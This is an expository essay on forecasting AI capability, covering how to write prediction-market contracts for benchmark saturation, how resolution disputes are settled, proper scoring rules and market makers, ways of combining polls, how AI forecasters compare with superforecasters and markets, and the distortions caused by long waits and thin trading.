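OpenAI stopped endorsing SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the audit of its faulty checks. Anyone can still run the benchmark, but a company that no longer trusts a test has little reason to publish a score on it. A contract that relies on developers' own announcements could therefore miss a qualifying model, and its price would depend on what companies choose to report.

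The largest gap comes from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a system has to work out for itself. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. If a contract paid out when any model reached 90%, without specifying a harness, both sides could cite an official score from the same day.

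The right score depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Someone comparing models should use the score from the common harness, while someone who wants to know what a customer could get out of Astra may prefer the higher score. Whoever writes the rules has to choose one before trading starts.

Traders had a smaller version of this argument in Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. After the contest, researchers ran an older model using a new procedure. One trader said the procedure included small hints on two of the problems, and argued that the result should be disqualified because it relied on software published after the olympiad. The trader admitted having a stake in the answer.

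### Who decides a dispute

On Kalshi, the company's staff decide how its contracts resolve. The most expensive test of this arrangement in early 2026 was over who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show. Traders had put $47.3 million into Kalshi's contracts on the question and more than $10 million into Polymarket's. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed some lyrics, but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket paid Yes. Under Kalshi's rules, dancing without singing didn't count, but the company considered it unclear whether she had sung. It used a clause that gives it sole discretion in ambiguous cases, stopped trading and settled at the last price, paying 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

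Someone who had bought Yes at 40 cents lost 14 cents, and someone who had bought No at 60 cents gained 14. If traders expect a market to settle at its last price, they can make money by predicting or moving that price, without having to predict the event. One Yes trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for about $3,700. The commission's chairman had stressed that exchanges write their own rulebooks.

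Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle Polymarket's disputes by staking their tokens on an answer. Those who vote with the minority lose tokens to the majority, so a voter earns money by guessing how the others will vote. Astral Codex Ten defends the system, arguing that the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to agree on and that the tokens lose value if people stop trusting the votes. This seems right for plain facts, but it is less convincing where a word has no settled meaning. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He then appeared in a jacket that some news organisations called a suit and others didn't, and the voters changed sides several times before choosing No.

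Astral Codex Ten counts one real breakdown, over a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. The voters had already decided that a tentative agreement in February didn't count. In March, holders of Yes contracts asked for a new vote when Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, and pushed it towards Yes. More recently, contracts on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran attracted over $170 million, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported new doubts about whether the exchange could settle them cleanly. A vote on whether to count a company's own grading of its AI's proofs would probably be more like the dispute over Zelensky's suit than a question of plain fact.

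Manifold usually lets whoever created a market decide how it resolves, so the result depends on one person's judgement. The creator of the market on publicly available models resolved it as No on 29 July 2025, relying on tests by MathArena, an independent group, in which no public model came close to gold. A trader asked for more time, pointing to a new paper that claimed a gold-level result from a public model. The creator refused because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled it many times, but offered to pay Yes traders twice their lost winnings if the same method, unchanged, worked on the 2026 problems.

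Metaculus staff and moderators apply the written criteria and can annul a question they can't settle fairly. People also use these criteria for private bets, as in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

### A contract on saturation

Steptoe advises exchanges to define the key terms, name the evidence in advance, limit their own discretion and try the rules on awkward cases before trading opens. The contract below follows this advice for a market on whether the invented test will saturate by the end of June 2027. "The Institute" and "the Laboratory" are imaginary testing organisations.

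> **Version.** The test is version 1.0, consisting of the 400 questions and the answer key in a sealed file. The exchange published the file's digital fingerprint on 4 January 2027.

The fingerprint lets anyone with access confirm later that the file is unchanged, without making the questions public. Without this clause, a new edition could determine how the contract resolves.

> **Harness.** The Institute uses version 2 of its standard harness. Systems may run code but may not use the internet, and they submit one answer to each question. Scores from other harnesses do not count.

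This excludes results like Astra's 99.9%. A contract about what customers can achieve should instead allow any harness that the public can use, with a limit on cost.

> **Tester.** Only scores measured by the Institute count. It runs each system five times and publishes the average. If it has not tested a system within 30 days of a trader's request, the Laboratory may test it under the same conditions.

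Averaging several runs removes much of the luck. Suppose a system scores 90% on average, with a standard deviation of about one point between runs. More than half the time, the best of five runs reaches 91%, but the average of five does so only about 1% of the time. The rules include the Laboratory because a capable system that nobody tests would otherwise count as a failure.

> **Threshold.** The event happens if three systems, from at least two developers, each average 360 or more correct answers.

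A single high score would show that one system was near the ceiling, but not that the test had stopped separating the best systems. With a ceiling of 372, three systems above 360 can be at most three percentage points apart, which is too little to show a real difference on 400 questions. The 360 threshold depends on the estimate that 28 questions are faulty. If 48 were faulty, the ceiling would be 352 and no system could reach the threshold. The drafters could let the threshold change with later audits, but traders would then also be betting on what the auditors find.

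> **Date.** The public must be able to use each system by 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027. The testers have until 31 August 2027 to publish its score.

There are two dates because a system may be released just before the deadline. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* similarly allowed a month after the olympiad for reports. Here the extra time is only for testing, so a model released in July can't qualify.

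> **Corrections.** Later changes to the questions or answer key do not affect this contract. The testers may correct their own errors in running the test or calculating scores until 31 August 2027.

If a March update fixes the 28 faulty answers, the contract will still use the old version of the test, which everyone will know is worse. But no one can gain or lose 6 percentage points overnight because of an edit.

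> **Withdrawal.** The contract continues even if the authors or an AI developer stops supporting the test. If neither tester can run it, the exchange pays each Yes share its average price over the 30 days before the first public notice of the problem, and each No share the rest of the dollar.

Authors often retire a test because scores have reached the ceiling, so paying No whenever they withdraw one would be simpler but would penalize traders who correctly predicted saturation. A 30-day average price is also harder to manipulate than the last price, which Kalshi used for the halftime show, though a determined trader could still influence the average in a thin market.

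> **Decider.** Before trading opens, the exchange names three people to settle anything these clauses leave open. They decide by majority and publish their reasons. None of them may trade this contract or work for an AI developer.

The majority rule corrects the lean towards Yes in the olympiad market. If each decider independently has a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful result, a majority of three accepts it 22% of the time, compared with 51% when either of two people can accept it alone. Choosing the deciders in advance also lets traders ask about awkward cases while they can still change their bets, as the Manifold traders did when they asked Christiano about the 2024 olympiad.

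## Choosing how to combine forecasts

Forecasters will disagree even when the rules are clear. Suppose three people put the chance that the invented test saturates by the end of June 2027 at 30%, 50% and 70%. An organiser who needs one number can let them trade or combine their probabilities with a formula. The organiser can also ask an AI system, which is a serious option in late 2026. Choosing among these methods requires a measure of accuracy, preferably one that rewards people for saying what they believe.

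### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The reported probability affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when $p = q$. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

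Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the organiser used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and a better score, 0.30, for claiming certainty.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its expected value is

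$$q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

and its slope, $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when $p$ is above it. Honest reporting therefore maximises this score too.

The two scores treat confident mistakes very differently. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, which is hardly a difference. Their logarithmic scores are -4.6 and -6.9, and someone who said 0% gets minus infinity. The logarithmic score is better when rare events matter, but a single typing error can ruin a forecaster's average. (Both proofs assume that forecasters want a good score. If only first place wins a prize, exaggeration can pay.)

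A score also needs a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models, without access to news, on 3,000 questions that Polymarket had already settled. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, which is better than 0.25. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of Yes outcomes, would have scored about 0.216. The models' understanding of the individual questions therefore improved on that baseline by only 0.024 to 0.033.

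### Order books

Suppose the order book on Kalshi or Polymarket has 100 contracts for sale at 42 cents and 200 at 45 cents, and the best offer to buy is 38 cents. A trader who wants 250 contracts immediately buys 100 at 42 cents and 150 at 45 cents, for $109.50. The cheapest remaining offer is now 45 cents, so the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell has risen from 40 cents to 41.5 cents.

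The organiser risks no money, because the traders' own stakes cover the payouts. Prices can also react quickly to news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a contract on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk announced on 27 June that it would be released just after 4 July, the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. A monthly survey could have taken weeks to reflect the news.

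An order book fails when nobody will take the other side of a trade. Someone who learns in March that a laboratory is about to release a much better model can't put that knowledge into the price if no one is offering to sell. The three forecasters in the example might trade once and then let the price go stale.

### A formula that always quotes a price

The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this problem with an automated market maker. Let $q_1$ be the number of Yes shares sold so far and $q_2$ the number of No shares. Each share pays $1 if it is right. The formula keeps a running total,

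$$C(q) = b\ln\left(e^{q_1/b} + e^{q_2/b}\right),$$

and a trader pays however much the purchase adds to that total. The current price of a Yes share is

$$p = \frac{e^{q_1/b}}{e^{q_1/b} + e^{q_2/b}}.$$

The sponsor chooses $b$, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

Suppose $b = 100$ and nobody has traded yet. The price is 50 cents and the total is $100\ln 2 = 69.31$. A trader who believes the probability of Yes is 70% can buy Yes shares until the price reaches 70 cents. At that price $e^{q_1/100} = 7/3$, so the trader buys about 84.7 shares. The total rises to $100\ln(10/3) = 120.40$, so the trader pays \$51.08.

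If the event happens, the shares pay $84.73 and the profit is $33.65. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $51.08. These amounts are exactly

$$100\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} = 33.65 \quad\text{and}\quad 100\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} = -51.08,$$

which is $b$ times the change in logarithmic score when the forecast moves from 50% to 70%. The formula thus pays each trader for improving on the previous price. A trader who makes a single trade, has enough money and cares only about the expected profit does best by moving the price to his or her honest probability.

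The payments also limit the sponsor's loss. If a second trader moves the price from 70 to 60 cents and the event happens, that trader loses $15.42. The sponsor then loses $33.65 - 15.42 = 18.23$, which depends only on the first and last prices. The sponsor loses the most, $b\ln 2$ or $69.31, if the price ends at $1 and the event happens.

A small $b$ is cheaper for the sponsor but makes the price easier for one trader to move. With $b = 10$, the sponsor risks only $6.93, but anyone with $5.11 can move the price from 50 to 70 cents. A sponsor who expects few trades might accept that. With a large $b$, a handful of traders may not have enough money or interest to move the price to where they think it should be.

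### Polls

The simplest way to combine the answers to a prediction poll is to average them, and there is a mathematical reason to expect an average to do well. For any set of forecasts,

$$\text{average Brier score} = \text{Brier score of the average} + \text{variance of the forecasts}.$$

If the event happens, forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% get Brier scores of 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 (lower is better), which average 0.277. The mean forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. Whenever people disagree, the group's mean forecast scores better than its members do on average, though it may still score worse than the best member.

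The median is often safer than the mean because a few careless answers can't move it far. In data that Alur and colleagues analysed, the median forecast from about 49 members of the public had a Brier score of 0.145, against 0.159 for the mean. With about eight superforecasters per question, the scores were nearly equal (0.111 for the median and 0.112 for the mean), presumably because superforecasters gave fewer wild answers.

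An organiser can also give people different weights. A formula for this is

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i a_i\,2^{-d_i/h}\,p_i}{\sum_i a_i\,2^{-d_i/h}},$$

where $a_i$ reflects a forecaster's record, $d_i$ is the age of the forecast in days, and $h$ is the time it takes a forecast to lose half its weight. Suppose $h$ is 30 days. Ana says 70% today, Ben said 30% two months ago, and Carla, whose record earns her double weight, said 60% last month. The simple mean is 53%, but the weighted one is 61%, mostly because Ben's forecast is old.

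Recency weights are easy to justify for AI, where a new model can make last month's forecast obsolete. Weights for past accuracy need more data than most organisers have. Suppose the true gap between two forecasters is 0.02 Brier points, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one question to the next. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions. Questions about AI benchmarks are far from independent, because one surprising release can settle a dozen of them.

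The last common adjustment pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. If two people start from 50% and each finds a separate clue that points to 70%, the odds multiply, and the evidence together supports

$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{7}{3} = \frac{49}{9}, \quad\text{or about } 84\%.$$

Averaging their answers gives only 70%. To correct for this, the organiser can average the logarithms of the odds and multiply by a factor $d$ above 1:

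$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With $d = \sqrt 3$, a value Alur and colleagues adopted from theoretical work, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% combine to give 82%. But if all three forecasters read the same leaderboard, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the correction makes the combined forecast overconfident. It also makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse. An organiser should test the correction on earlier questions before using it.

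### Markets compared with polls

The best direct comparison of markets and polls comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls over two seasons of a forecasting tournament with 261 questions. Traders used an order book and competed on earnings. People in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

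Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

An organiser who plans only to average the answers therefore has some reason to prefer a market. The winning polls relied on teamwork and on feedback from many earlier questions, so the result doesn't show that a poll of strangers would beat Polymarket.

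Who makes the forecasts may matter as much as how they are combined. On 76 questions from forecasting platforms, Alur and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.074 for the superforecasters' median, 0.097 for the market price and 0.104 for the public's median. Both polls used the median, but only the superforecasters' was more accurate than the market price. However, 76 questions is a small sample.

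### Asking for a whole distribution

A single probability answers only one yes-or-no question. To learn what someone expects of a score, an organiser can ask for the chance of reaching each of several thresholds. The forecaster who in January 2026 predicted 87% on the invented test for July, with an 80% chance of a score between 84% and 90%, might give these answers:

| Best score in July 2026 | Stated chance | Result (score was 88%) | Brier score |
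|---|---|---|---|
| At least 84% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| At least 87% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| At least 90% | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.09. Adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold gives the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards forecasters for reporting their whole distribution honestly. A market can do something similar with a separate share for each range of scores. Under Hanson's rule with $n$ ranges and equal starting prices, the sponsor can lose at most $b\ln n$, which is about $230 for ten ranges with $b = 100$.

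When the question is about a date, the organiser should ask each forecaster for the chance that the event happens by each of several deadlines and the chance that it never happens. Suppose someone gives saturation a 35% chance by the end of June 2027, 60% by the end of December, and 15% for never. Drawing a straight line between the two deadlines puts the median in mid-October. If the organiser drops the "never" answer and rescales the rest, the median moves to late August, nearly two months earlier, although the forecaster's view hasn't changed.

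Software can also distort forecasts. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter in its questions on AI benchmarks. If such a limit halved the width of the forecast above, the forecaster would have to enter an 80% range of 85.5% to 88.5%, despite believing the score has only a 48% chance of falling within it. Readers would then mistake the interface's limit for the forecaster's overconfidence.

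Two ways to combine distributions are to average the probabilities at each threshold and to average people's medians and ranges. The first is better when opinion has split into camps. Suppose half the group expects a score very close to 84% and the other half expects one very close to 90%. Averaging the probabilities preserves both peaks, while averaging the medians and ranges produces a confident forecast of 87%, a score that nobody in the group expects.

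### AI forecasters on past questions

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with a harness that lets it search for news, make several forecasts and combine them. Researchers can test one quickly on questions with known answers, but they must stop it from finding those answers. For example, a search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article updated after the supposed forecast date.

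The AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater, runs ten separate searches and forecasts for each question. A supervising model then searches again to resolve disagreements among the forecasts. The supervisor's answer replaces the simple average only if its confidence in the change is high, and a final correction moves the result away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found that a supervisor that only tried to pick the best of the ten forecasts did worse than simple averaging (0.119 against 0.114), while one that could search did slightly better (0.1125).

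On 498 past questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, the complete system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. When they replaced every heavily suspect forecast with 50%, the system's score before the final corrections worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This small change is reassuring, but their automatic detector had missed 9 of the 25 leaks they found by hand in a sample.

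They also built a harder test from markets on politics, economics and technology, with at least 5,000 contracts traded in each. Here the system trailed the market:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| One-third AIA Forecaster, two-thirds price | 0.106 |

Combining the system's forecast with the market price helped, which means the forecast contained information that the price did not. The gain is modest, and the 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 questions, at five dates each, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent forecasts would be.

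On the 76 ForecastBench questions from forecasting platforms, the mixture scored 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075. The system had already received the market price as an input on these questions, and without it scored 0.085. The price was useful in both tests, but adding it a second time did not help.

### AI forecasters on future questions

Live tests avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. Alur and colleagues ran one in August 2025, in which the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). Only 64 markets had closed by the end of the test, too few to show which was more accurate, and all of them closed within days of the forecasts. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than forecasting 50% every time, which shows how much it depended on news.

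ForecastBench releases 500 new questions every two weeks, half generated from data series such as economic statistics and half taken from forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. GPT-4.5 had largely copied the market prices that the organisers gave it, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

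The gap has since narrowed or closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters ($p$ = 0.41 for Cassi's and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others). These results don't rule out a real difference in either direction. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms, which no AI had done before.

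The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they and the newest systems have answered different questions. The organisers adjust each score for question difficulty, using models tested in between to link the two groups. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that each adjustment adds uncertainty, and that with many systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

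AI forecasters look weaker when compared with market prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, examined 527 ForecastBench entrants as of 11 August. None had clearly beaten the market prices they were given, after a correction for the number of tests, and 442 had scored worse. The superforecasters' median hadn't clearly beaten the prices either. Someone who already has a good market price therefore has little reason to replace it with an AI forecast, though combining the two might help.

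Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions about the future. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average lead per question:

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | -11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | -8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | -17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | -20.0 |
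| Spring 2026 | -1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 |

The score is roughly 100 times the difference in logarithmic score. A score of -20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and at -0.26 the difference is negligible. The professionals' summer lead is far from statistically significant ($p = 0.935$). For the spring round, which had 297 scored questions for the bots, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from -4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a small lead.

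Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. Wilson reports that four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored -12.08, much worse than the best ten, so adding forecasters doesn't help when most of the new ones are weak.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the placings. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results.

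Trading is a harder test, because a forecaster profits only by being more accurate than the price. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. Over 57 days from January to March 2026, the models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they traded for only the last month, the average loss was 1.1%. Specialised companies have since claimed profits. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch has gained 6% on $100,000 since June, and that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These results may not be representative, because people who lost money with similar bots are less likely to have told a journalist.

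Most of this evidence concerns yes-or-no questions that resolve soon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers lean towards the shortest horizons. Conditional questions, which count only if some other event happens first, also seem harder for AI systems. Researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in late 2026 thought that the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

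Forecasts from several AI models also provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts. Li and colleagues found that models tended to do badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 between their squared errors on recent events. If three models all forecast 70%, their agreement isn't a good reason to raise the combined forecast to 84%.

### Which method to use

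With fewer than about ten forecasters, a poll is the obvious choice, and taking the median is enough. So few people will rarely trade in a market, and their track records are usually too short to justify giving some forecasters more weight than others. The organiser can learn more by asking for ranges as well as single probabilities, and by repeating the poll whenever a major model comes out.

With a few dozen regular participants, giving recent forecasts more weight is worthwhile from the start, and weighting forecasters by their past accuracy becomes worthwhile once enough questions have resolved. If the participants like trading and get news at different times, an automated market maker is a reasonable alternative. An order book needs enough traders to keep both buy and sell offers open, which usually means using a public exchange.

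A small budget now buys many more forecasts than it used to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, reports that a FutureSearch forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, forecasting 20 questions monthly for three months would cost $480. Running Hanson's market maker on the same 20 questions with $b = 100$ could lose up to $1,386, though probably much less. Human superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten, so they make most sense for a few questions that an expensive decision depends on.

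For a question that resolves within weeks and has a busy market, the market price is the best starting point. If the price is 40% and a good AI forecaster estimates 55% without seeing it, giving the AI forecast the one-third weight from the AIA Forecaster's test produces a combined forecast of 45%. That weight comes from a 2025 system and heavily traded markets, so a newer system or a thinly traded contract would justify moving further from the price.

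Polls have the advantage over markets on questions that resolve more than about six months away. Atanasov's polls outperformed markets most on early forecasts for long questions, and traders dislike tying up money for that long. An AI forecast is still cheap enough to include as one forecast among several, but hardly any of the tests above ran long enough to check forecasts made a year ahead, so it shouldn't be used alone.

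## Thin trading, long waits and inside information

Traders' dislike of tying up money distorts long-term prices by a calculable amount. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system scores 95% on a hypothetical new robotics benchmark by December 2030, four years away. It trades at 15 cents, although everyone who has studied the question thinks 5 cents would be right. They could correct the price by buying No at 85 cents, but they would earn more by leaving their money in the bank.

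### What a four-year wait does to a price

A buyer of No pays 85 cents and can expect 95 cents back on average, because the contract pays $1 with a probability of 95%. The annual return is

$$\left(\frac{95}{85}\right)^{1/4} - 1 = 2.8\%.$$

A deposit at 4% turns the same 85 cents into 99.4 cents with almost no risk, so the sceptics don't bet and the price remains three times too high.

More generally, let $q$ be the true probability, $r$ the interest rate and $T$ the number of years to wait. Buying No beats the deposit only if the price of Yes is above $1 - (1-q)/(1+r)^T$, and buying Yes beats it only if the price is below $q/(1+r)^T$. In the example these limits are 18.8 cents and 4.3 cents. Between them, someone who believes 5% has no reason to trade in either direction. The distance between the limits is $1 - 1/(1+r)^T$, whatever the probability:

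| Time until the contract settles | Range of prices that nobody corrects, at 4% interest |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 cent |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents |
| 2 years | 7.5 cents |
| 4 years | 14.5 cents |

Inside that range, the price depends on people who trade for other reasons, such as enthusiasts who enjoy betting on robots. Long-term prices tend to be too high for unlikely events, because most of the range lies above the true probability, and too low for near-certain ones. A reader who sees a price of 15 cents on a four-year contract can conclude only that informed opinion puts the probability between 0.6% and 17.5%.

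A sceptic can sell the contract before 2030. If the price of Yes falls to 5 cents within a year, the sceptic can sell No at 95 cents and make 11.8%. But someone has to buy it, and a new buyer at 95 cents would expect to earn nothing. The plan works mainly if bad news persuades the enthusiasts to sell their Yes contracts.

The result changes if the exchange pays interest on open positions. At 4% a year, interest on the 85 cents adds 14.4 cents over four years, so the buyer of No expects 109.4 cents, or 6.5% a year. That is 10 cents more than the deposit would return, which equals the error in the price. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket began paying it on some long-dated contracts in 2025, both initially at about 4%. Their terms for late 2026 are unconfirmed, and a trader would need to check whether they cover the contract in question. Even with interest,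 some people will hesitate to leave money on a young exchange for four years.

Most traders avoid the problem by betting on the near future. Asterisk found that even among markets that might have some public value, most of the money was on questions that settle within 90 days.

### Spread and depth

Contracts on AI capability attract little money even when they settle soon. In late October 2026, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported $6 million of trading on when the company would go public. The Italian news site Fanpage.it, in *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos*, put trading on that model's release date at almost $3 million. Questions about what a model can do are usually smaller still, while Asterisk counted hundreds of millions of dollars on single political events:

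| What people bet on | Amount traded |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump's inauguration | $400 million |
| A US government shutdown | $288 million |
| Super Bowl halftime performers (Kalshi) | $47.3 million |
| When Anthropic goes public (Polymarket) | $6 million |
| When Anthropic releases Claude Mythos (Polymarket) | Almost $3 million |
| AI gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad (Polymarket) | About $1 million |
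| AI gold at the 2026 olympiad (Polymarket) | $10,014 |

The "best AI model" contracts are much busier, but they forecast only rank.

Volume is a crude guide to how far to trust a price, because it counts the same dollar again each time it changes hands. The spread, which is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, is more informative. On 4 November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed 18% for a valuation between $1.75 and $2 trillion. Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85 cents, so traders had reason to buy Yes only if they thought the probability was above 21%, and No only if they thought it was below 15%. Traders with estimates of 16% and 20% had equally little reason to buy either. This was the busiest of the listed ranges, with $127,216 traded. Buying Yes on all seven listed ranges would have cost 111.5 cents, though together they could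 pay at most a dollar.

Depth is the amount for sale near the current price, and it limits how much a well-informed trader can earn. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents, and a day of research would show that it is worth 55. If only 300 contracts are for sale below 55 cents, at an average of 45, the expected profit is $30. Few people would do a day of research for $30. Someone with a motive to raise the price could also push it to 55 cents with only $135 and take a screenshot.

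Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts show what can happen in thinly traded markets. They averaged $8,000 of trading each, according to Asterisk. One would pay out if Germany had more than 35,000 cases by a date in late December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it resolved Yes. A single miss is weak evidence that the price was wrong, since 3% events do happen, but with so little trading, hardly anyone stood to gain much from checking it.

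The 5,703 settled markets in the same study provide more systematic evidence. Among those that ran for 90 days or more, the ones with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, there was no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Popular questions may be easier to forecast, so the result doesn't prove that more trading improves accuracy. But it suggests that thin trading is a bigger worry on long questions, which traders avoid.

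For a thin contract, quoting the two offers is better than quoting the displayed price. The Anthropic contract, for example, is more accurately reported as "between 15% and 21%" than as "18%".

### Paying people to correct the price

A sponsor can fix thin trading with an automated market maker such as Hanson's, but this helps much less with long waits. Suppose the sponsor runs the robotics contract with $b = 1{,}000$, and a trader moves the price from 15 cents to the correct 5 cents. The trade ties up $1,099 until the end of 2030, for an expected profit of $51. The same money on deposit at 4% would earn $187. A larger subsidy, meaning a higher $b$, doesn't help, because the stake, the profit and the lost interest all grow in proportion. The sponsor would do better to pay interest on traders' stakes as well, which would cost $187 for this trade.

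Exchanges' incentive schemes may soon face new requirements in the United States. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed standards for them on 3 December 2026, as Jarvis and Keely (2026) reported in *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*.

With a prize pool, forecasters don't have to tie up their own money. The sponsor sets aside, say, $10,000 and divides it among them according to their scores. The wait still reduces the reward, since $1,000 in four years is worth $855 today at a 4% discount rate, and many forecasters will lose interest long before then. The sponsor can pay part of the money each year for questions that settle along the way. The Hypermind tournament on MATH and MMLU had a suitable schedule for this, because its sponsor asked for the best score on 30 June in each of four successive years, so forecasters got their first results within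 a year.

Short questions can also support a long forecast directly. For the robotics contract, a sponsor could ask whether the best score will pass 40% by December 2027, and what the chance of 95% by 2030 would be in each case. Suppose forecasters put the earlier event at 30%. If it happens, they think the chance for 2030 is 12%, and if it doesn't, 2%. The long forecast is then

$$0.3 \times 12\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 5\%.$$

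The 30% can come from a market that settles in a year, where the interest rate hardly matters. The 12% and 2% are still judgements that nobody can check until 2030. At least the sponsor can see where people disagree, and has a forecast ready for either result in 2027.

Another approach is to settle a short-term contract at the long-term contract's price a year from now. Traders then get their money back sooner, but they are betting on what other traders will think, and those traders may fail to correct the same error.

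### The forecaster who knew GPT-4's score

The people who know most about AI benchmarks often work for the companies that build the models. They see scores months before the public does, and some choose the release dates. One forecaster in Hypermind's tournament withdrew from the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result many months early. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was far too low, so his knowledge would probably have improved it.

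When he mentioned this in an online discussion, another reader replied that a prediction market is not a stock market, and that people should encourage insiders to trade because the purpose is an accurate forecast. Someone else disagreed strongly, arguing that insider trading wrongs the company that trusted the employee or tester with a secret, not the market, and that a promise of confidentiality rules out betting on the secret as much as leaking it to a journalist.

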